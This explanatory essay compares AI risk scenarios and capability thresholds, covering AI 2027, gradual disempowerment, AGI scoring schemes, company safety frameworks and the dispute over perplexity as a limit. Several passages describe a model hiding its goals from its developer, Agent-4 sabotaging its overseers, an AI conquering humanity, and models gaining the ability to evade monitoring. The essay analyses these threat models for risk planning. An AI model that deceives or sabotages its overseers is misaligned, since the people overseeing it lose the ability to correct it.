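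Three months earlier, their model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team. For one of the new forecasts, they kept the model but used only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Fewer than 4% of the simulated futures would match, and if the model failed because it leaves something out, those futures leave it out too. The team looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. Simpler extrapolations, most of which ignore any further acceleration from AI, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

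The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer largely confirming METR's findings but soon had doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that evidence about automated AI research can't settle whether superintelligence would quickly follow, because progress in other fields may need data that a laboratory can't produce for itself. This evidence therefore gives people who already expected such an obstacle no reason to change their minds.

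He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. More productive researchers can use more computing power well, so Anthropic has probably given them more for their experiments. According to one model, if the supply of computing power had grown to twice its trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

METR's report also described informal polls in which Anthropic staff said that AI made them up to twelve times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That comparison was with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already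 contributed. Still, the range from 1.3 to 12 is so wide that any date that depends on the true speed-up deserves little trust.

The scenario's causal steps don't depend on its dates. If automated research arrives in 2031, a laboratory could still mistake a deceptive model for an honest one. The dates matter for choosing safeguards, because a company that expects a theft in February 2027 is limited to the security it can install in two months.

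### Losing control without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe called gradual disempowerment, which requires neither hostile AI nor a plot. As AI outperforms human experts at more kinds of work, people lose influence over the institutions they depend on. Jedlička summarises how this happens in the economy, culture and the state. Companies replace their workers and then their decision-makers with AI, until humans hardly matter to production. AI-generated material comes to drive cultural development and may exploit people's weaknesses. Government becomes an efficient bureaucracy that AI runs and citizens can't influence.

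Losses in one area can cause losses in another. A government funded mainly by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Suppose that wages supply 60% of its revenue now but only 5% in thirty years, when most of the rest comes from companies run by AI. A general strike would then barely reduce its revenue, and it would have more to fear from the companies than from the voters. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each employer would have a good commercial reason to replace workers, and those who refused would lose customers to rivals who didn't.

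Economic output and AI test scores could follow smooth curves throughout, and there would be no particular day on which humans lost control. This would be a historical break without a blow-up or a jump from trend.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which are abrupt, with ones that accumulate from less severe harms. In her "perfect storm" scenario, AI manipulates people, makes cyberattacks and biological attacks easier, extends surveillance, destabilises the economy and infringes people's rights. None of these harms would destroy a society by itself, but together they weaken its ability to recover until a further shock sets off an irreversible collapse.

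For example, suppose a society can recover from any shock up to size 100. A cyberattack of size 70 damages it, but it recovers. If years of fraud, distrust and unemployment have lowered the limit to 60, the same attack causes it to collapse. The collapse might take only weeks, but its cause would be the slow weakening, and AI need not have improved suddenly.

Both accounts explain their causes clearly but give no dates or thresholds, so they are hard to test. A falling share of income from work would be an early sign of disempowerment. Capital's share of American income has been rising since 2000, but this is weak evidence because the rise began long before AI could do much work. A country where AI did most of the work and voters still decided how to tax and spend the proceeds would count strongly against Kulveit and colleagues' account. Kasirzadeh's account would be less plausible if harms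 from AI grew for years while societies recovered from attacks and crises as quickly as before.

### People who fight back

Part of Jedlička's complaint about the lack of resistance in these stories is that both contain plenty of positive feedback, in which one harm makes another worse, but no negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a response that reduces it. He finds this hard to reconcile with history. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike over AI, campaigners have gone on hunger strike, and saboteurs have tried to poison training data. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

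He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government controls both AI companies and public debate more tightly, so the same technology could have different effects in each place. Even within a country, people might split into "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or friendships depend on AI, and radicals who have lost their work or independence to it.

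These omissions are real, but the history doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The looms and threshing machines stayed, and Jedlička says that the revolts often had only a short-lived effect. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where employers no longer need workers. They also suggest that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. Resistance is therefore much more likely to change the early part of their scenario than its outcome. It could also make things worse if a frightened government responded by automating its police.

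*AI 2027* includes protests, subpoenas and foreign demands for a pause, but this resistance fails. Two changed votes on the committee would have stopped Agent-4, so an analyst can examine specifics such as who sits on the committee.

Jedlička's "social singularity" is a break that people cause by expecting the technological one. It occurs when the response to AI's expected arrival is powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so not every protest or delayed law counts. It could come years before superintelligence and might prevent it, which would make the prediction of a technological singularity self-defeating.

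This changes the concept's meaning more than it revives it. In Vinge's singularity, superhuman minds cause the change, while in Jedlička's, ordinary people with strong beliefs about the future do. His kind could happen even if the original idea were completely confused. He also doesn't say how much redirection is enough. Presumably a one-year delay to one company's model isn't enough and a worldwide ban is, but an observer would have to decide where to draw the line between them.

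The idea improves risk analysis in one way, because it makes forecasts part of the events they describe. Lifland and colleagues now call for a pause, or at least a substantial slowing of AI development. Their forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it would not have failed if governments took this advice and no superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027. But people who had never believed the forecast would take that absence as proof that they were right.

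### Twelve endings

The physicist Max Tegmark has compiled twelve possible outcomes of advanced AI. Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, arranges them in six pairs:

| One outcome | Its supposed opposite | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Egalitarian utopia | Property rights |
| AI as protector god | AI as enslaved god | Whether AI guides people or they confine it |
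| AI as conqueror | AI as humanity's descendant | How AI treats people and their culture |
| AI as benevolent dictator | Human self-destruction | Whether there is anyone left to rule |
| AI as zookeeper | Surveillance state, as in *1984* | Freedom and privacy |
| AI as gatekeeper, preventing rival AIs | Return to simpler technology | Whether AI controls its surroundings |

Harillo Pla objects that people usually present the singularity as a choice between opposites, and he suggests a middle option for each pair. Between the two utopias, for instance, people could own property within limits. He adds that a superintelligence might mix the outcomes, keeping some people as if in a zoo and honouring others as ancestors, depending on what suited its goals in each place.

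The last suggestion is useful because it warns planners against treating the outcomes as exclusive. The complaint about opposites is weaker, since Harillo Pla made the pairs himself and some of them are hardly opposites. A benevolent dictatorship and human extinction, for example, differ in many ways besides whether there are people to rule. His definition of the singularity as AI becoming uncontrollable also doesn't fit three of the outcomes. In the "enslaved god" outcome, people control the AI, and in two others they destroy themselves or give up the technology before a singularity can happen.

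The original list and the compromises describe only where the world ends up, so they are not risk scenarios. The conqueror outcome, for example, could come about in different ways. In *AI 2027*, an AI conquers humanity after hiding its goals from the company that built it, so better ways of detecting deception might have prevented it. An AI could also conquer humanity after criminals stole it and removed its safeguards, in which case better security would have helped more. The two routes end the same way but differ in how likely they are and where someone could intervene. "AI as conqueror" gives roughly the consequence in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, but not the path or the probability.

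A list of endings can still show that people who agree about the dangers want different futures. Planners can also check their scenarios against it to see which outcomes they have neglected.

### Harms that already happen

Some critics find all these scenarios too remote, and think that "tangible" risks should mean harms that AI already causes. A recruitment system may mark down applicants from one ethnic group, or an employer may replace its translators with AI. In other documented cases, people developed delusions while using chatbots intensively. The victims can describe what happened to them, courts can award damages, and researchers can measure whether a remedy works. The critics object that focusing on an imaginary 2030 takes officials' attention away from these people.

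That is a good reason to deal with present harms, but not to consider only those. Analysts of nuclear reactors showed that a harm can be described concretely even if it hasn't happened. Descriptions of present harms can also be vague. The claim that "AI is biased" doesn't help a regulator much until someone names the system, the decision and the people it treats unfairly.

Records of everyday harm are also of little use for predicting catastrophes. If a bank's AI unfairly refuses a thousand loans this year, an analyst can estimate how many it will refuse next year, but can't use those data to estimate the chance that someone will use AI to design a pandemic. If Kasirzadeh is right that the two kinds of risk are connected, measures against fraud, surveillance and unemployment also make a collapse less likely. They would do much less to stop a spy from copying a model, or to reveal that Agent-4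 was sabotaging its overseers.

*AI 2027* is by far the best specified of the proposed future scenarios, though mostly for the years before 2028. None of the scenarios includes a probability for its whole chain of events, so an analyst would have to estimate one before using them as risk triplets.

| | *AI 2027*, first ending | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulating harms | Social singularity | Tegmark's twelve outcomes |
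|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting capability | AI that speeds up AI research | AI that outdoes experts in many fields | AI in wide use, not necessarily superhuman | None, only the belief that a threshold is near | Superintelligence, in most cases |
| Causal steps | Automated research, hidden goals, wide use, attack | People lose their economic role, then their cultural and political influence | Many harms weaken society until a shock breaks it | Expectation, organised reaction, change in AI's course | None |
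| Period | 2025 to 2030 | No dates | No dates | Before any technological threshold, possibly instead of it | No dates |
| Outcome | Human extinction | Permanent loss of human influence | Irreversible collapse | Anything from a halt to AI to a stronger status quo | Anything from utopia to extinction |
| Early signs | A stolen model, sabotaged safety research | A falling share of income from work | Slower recovery from attacks and crises | Mass movements for or against AI | None |
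| What would count against it | No superhuman programmer in 2027, or AI that automates research while reasoning in faithful English | Voters keep their influence after AI does most of the work | Harms grow but societies recover as quickly as before | Strong expectations leave AI's course unchanged | Nothing, because it makes no prediction |

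## Is artificial general intelligence any clearer, and can capability thresholds take its place?

People who would replace the singularity with concrete scenarios often begin those scenarios with the arrival of AGI, so anything unclear about AGI makes the scenarios unclear too. Suppose an insurer promises a power company $50 million if an AGI damages its grid before 2031. In 2029 an AI system causes a blackout. It writes software better than any person, but it can't remember what it did the day before. The policy specifies the victim, the harm, the period and the sum, but nobody can tell whether the insurer has to pay, because nobody can tell whether the system counts as an AGI.

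Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has several definitions. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hendrix, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, 2025). OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a test of $100 billion in profit, which would make a system's status as AGI depend on its developer's finances. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) mentions other definitions, ranging from human-level intelligence to a new, transhuman form of life. AGI is ambiguous in the same way as the singularity, so a scenario that relies on it must define it before anyone can say whether the scenario has come true.

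### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is empty and that a better definition won't fix it. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025), he calls AGI an illusion that distorts how governments deal with digital technology. He attributes the illusion to three mistaken beliefs: that a machine can have "general" intelligence, when machines only have skills at particular tasks; that machines have desires and an urge to survive; and that a machine that calculates well enough will have unlimited power over the physical world.

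Only the first of these is relevant to whether AGI is a clear idea. Someone can define a machine that matches an educated adult at every kind of thinking without deciding whether it wants anything or could get hold of steel and permits. If Mueller is right about desires and power, such a machine would be less dangerous than many people fear, but it would still count as AGI.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychometrics, the study of mental testing, has a definition of general intelligence, and that AI researchers have mostly argued about the subject without it. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on arithmetic and on puzzles with shapes. Psychologists use these correlations to calculate a common factor, which they call g. The claim that g exists is testable, because the scores might have turned out to be unrelated.

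But g describes how people differ from one another, and machines may not follow the same pattern. You can safely assume that a person who can prove theorems also remembers this morning's conversation, but you can't assume this about an AI. Good results on a few tests are therefore much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's.

A better reply to Mueller doesn't assume a common factor. A decathlon score adds up points from ten events without assuming that a single athletic ability underlies them all, and "general" can mean broad in the same way. Mueller could still object that the choice of events is arbitrary. That is a fair complaint about any such score, but "general" would still have a meaning.

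### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ten-part test for AI. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 signatories include Tegmark and Marcus, who complains that nobody has defined the singularity.

"A Definition of AGI" takes its ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities based on a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. Each ability's points are split among narrower abilities. For long-term memory storage, for example, a system can earn 4 points for learning associations, such as a user's preferences, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and films, and 3 for remembering things word for word.

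| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Unlike an ordinary benchmark, the method specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available and reword questions in case a company has trained its model on them. Different graders may reach different totals, but they have to show where they disagree. The insurer would have much less to argue about if it wrote "an AI that scores at least 95" into the policy.

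The total depends heavily on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other choices would be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 25 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 25 equally, it would rise to about 83.

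Adding the points also lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with 90 points but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well as the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a rival measure. One simple way to penalize gaps is to multiply the ten scores, each as a fraction of 10, and take the tenth root. GPT-5 then gets zero because one of its scores is zero. If it earned one point for storing memories, its total would rise from 57 to 58, but its multiplied score would rise from 0 to 49 percent. A reader who saw only a graph of the multiplied score might think that a discontinuity had occurred.

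The score also has a ceiling. Its mathematics section stops at roughly the level of calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks there in 2025, so the wave of AI proofs in 2026, the clearest jump from trend so far, could not have raised the score. This isn't a flaw in a definition of *human-level* AI, but anyone watching the score for signs of a historical break would have missed the one in mathematics.

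A list of human abilities also may not be the right one for judging risk. Hendrycks and colleagues treat some of AI's strengths as "contortions" that hide a weakness. A model may reread a huge file of notes because it can't form memories, or search the web because it can't reliably recall facts. They have good reasons to distrust these workarounds, which are inefficient and can fail on work that lasts for weeks. But an attacker that hacks a power station can do the same damage whether it remembered the password or looked it up.

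Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that danger begins at 100 points. They list several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, among them:

- "pandemic AI", which can design and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic;
- "cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out complex attacks on essential services;
- "self-sustaining AI", which can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself;
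- "recursive AI", which can do all the work of creating much better AI without people.

Most well-educated adults couldn't design a virus, so an AI that scores 100 points might not be able to either. An AI that scores lower because it can't hear might still be able to design one. The total score is therefore mostly a distraction for a government worried about pandemics. The insurer could likewise drop "AGI" from the policy and cover any blackout that an AI system causes.

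### Lines that companies draw for themselves

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers specified safeguards or decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, AI companies use their safety frameworks to name in advance abilities that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. They then test for those abilities. In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 4 out of 100 succeed without it and 5 out of 100 with it, the model has made little difference. If 40 out of 100 succeed with it, the company has a problem, regardless of whether the model counts as AGI.

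AI that automates AI research is the threshold closest to the singularity, since it would start recursive self-improvement. In the first half of 2025, the three leading companies had two lines each:

| Framework | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Full automation of AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by new model generations in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Strong security at the lower line; at the upper, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
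| Anthropic, May 2025 | AI that can fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI that can dramatically speed up the growth of effective computing power | Stronger security at each line, and an argument that the company has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | AI progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, for example twice as fast | AI that can replace any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost | Stronger protection against theft at each line |

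OpenAI's rule about model generations is the easiest of these to check. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, the threshold is a fifth of that, or four weeks, and anyone with access to the company's records can look up the dates. This measure is close to the generation time that Ord wants governments to ask about. But the company decides what counts as a generation, and the threshold is met only after several months of very fast progress, when an earlier warning would have been more useful.

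Anthropic's lower threshold refers to a familiar role, the junior employee. It is hard to apply when AI does 95% of the job and fails at the rest, or when the job itself changes because junior researchers now spend their days supervising AI. Asking laboratory staff doesn't resolve the difficulty either, because their estimates of how much AI speeds up work have ranged from 1.3 times to 12 times.

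Google DeepMind's lower line requires a measure of progress and a trend to compare it with. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how much the choice of trend can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic scored its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on an internal capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the method, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. A model can therefore get a score without taking every test, much as examiners can compare students who sat different exams.

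The index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. If the old trend ended with Claude Opus 4.5, the new rate was 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. If it ended with the next model, Opus 4.6, the new rate was 67.4 points a year, more than four times as fast. If a company had set its threshold at twice the usual pace, only the second rate would have crossed it. Both rates come from the same scores, but the higher one relies mostly on the gap between two models released two months apart, so it could easily be noise. Waiting for more models to settle the question, however, would have used up the time that the threshold was meant to provide.

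Tests also become less useful for ruling out dangerous abilities as AI improves. If a model fails at tasks much easier than a real attack, the company can conclude that it couldn't carry out the attack, but if it passes every task, the company learns only that the model is at least that good. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies justify releasing their models partly by such upper limits on risk, and that tests hard enough to provide them are running out. The essay suggests using unsolved problems. This would provide some harder tests, but a model's failure to prove a famous conjecture is little evidence of whether it could help a terrorist.

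Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned that such commitments depend on accurate tests, which were not on track. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A threshold can therefore be clearly defined and still be hard to observe. This is a different problem from the singularity's vagueness, and money and better tests can reduce it.

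The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI connects capability thresholds to scenarios. Companies that sign it commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. Starting with scenarios is the right order, because a company that has worked out how an attack would happen knows which ability to test. The weakness is that each company decides how many scenarios are enough and how detailed they should be.

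### One number for every laboratory

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a much simpler kind of threshold. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

During its first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. For each fragment, it gives every possible continuation a probability. Take the probability p that it gave to the continuation that actually came, and calculate −log p. The average of these numbers over the whole text is the loss:

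loss = average of (−log p)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model makes three predictions and gives the right continuation a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. Its average loss, using natural logarithms, is 1.39. Its perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Lower is better for both measures, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

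Pachocki thinks most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from the simple process of prediction, so progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in AI. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the losses he released: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

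Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built a policy on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) reports their two principles, that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that passing each capability threshold should require companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

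The proposal includes a quantity that a company can measure, unlike most talk of the singularity, so Downes was too harsh in thinking it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But the proposal is unfinished. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't.

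Perplexity is a useful yardstick partly because it never hits a ceiling, as a test does when models get every question right. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. A company can also measure it before the later stages of training, while there is still time to stop.

### Kaplan's reply

Those later stages are the problem. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't register this stage at all. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, and compared some older models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic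 の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable by 12 points. Loss also failed to track capability, on a smaller scale, in Anthropic's models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.

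OpenAI's whole record has this limitation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from having models reason at length before answering, neither of which lowers perplexity. Yet GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the measure that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

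Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. By this measure 2026 did bring a break in the trend, although DeepMind's index showed none. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but says that OpenAI admits to having tested on a small amount of text. The difference matters for planning because a company would need nearly three years to go from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

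Kaplan also objects that if the number became a limit, companies could shift it by changing how they organise training or format the test. For example, a company close to the limit might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. The model would look worse at predicting code but end up just as good at writing it. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous than pretraining. Lorica reports a further objection from Anthropic, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train their models.

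An outsider could not use loss to compare two companies either. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) emphasises, so a loss of 0.8 at one company has no known equivalent at the other. Only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Measuring loss on a shared sample of text would fix part of this, provided nobody trained on it.

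The hardest problem is knowing what a given loss means. Altman and Brockman want limits on AI "relative to people", but a loss of 0.70 doesn't compare a model with people, who don't write programs by guessing the next fragment. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki knows that groundbreaking mathematics arrived at about 0.76 because it has already happened. If the ability to evade human monitoring arrives at 0.72, a limit of 0.70 is too late, and measuring the loss more precisely would not reveal that.

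Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that American, European, British and Chinese rules for advanced AI largely assumed that more pretraining was the way to more capable models, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. Such rules can miss large gains made after pretraining, such as the gap in capability between GPT-4o and o1.

### Choosing what to measure

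Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Combining them is messier than using a single number, and each is harder to measure than loss. But the last two correspond to something that could go wrong, while a fall in perplexity is dangerous only because of the abilities that may come with it. Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

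Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar choice in a proposal to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition with three properties: restricting the activity it covers should slow AI progress, the restriction should still work if companies relabel their work to get around it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does well on the third property within one company but poorly on the first two.

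They also accept an imprecise definition, as long as it errs toward counting harmless work as dangerous rather than the reverse. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. That would be clear and hard to evade, but it would also restrict safety research, so they propose a more complicated definition and accept some disputes about it. A regulator could treat AGI the same way, for example by requiring safeguards from 80 points without settling whether 100 is the right threshold for AGI.

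A scenario can suggest a better quantity than either an intelligence score or a loss. In the blackout example, the laboratory finished a new model every four weeks but needed ten weeks to review one. A regulator could forbid the laboratory to begin training a new model while more than one finished model was waiting for review. An inspector could count the waiting models in an afternoon, but would also have to check what a review involved, because managers could shorten the queue by making reviews less thorough.
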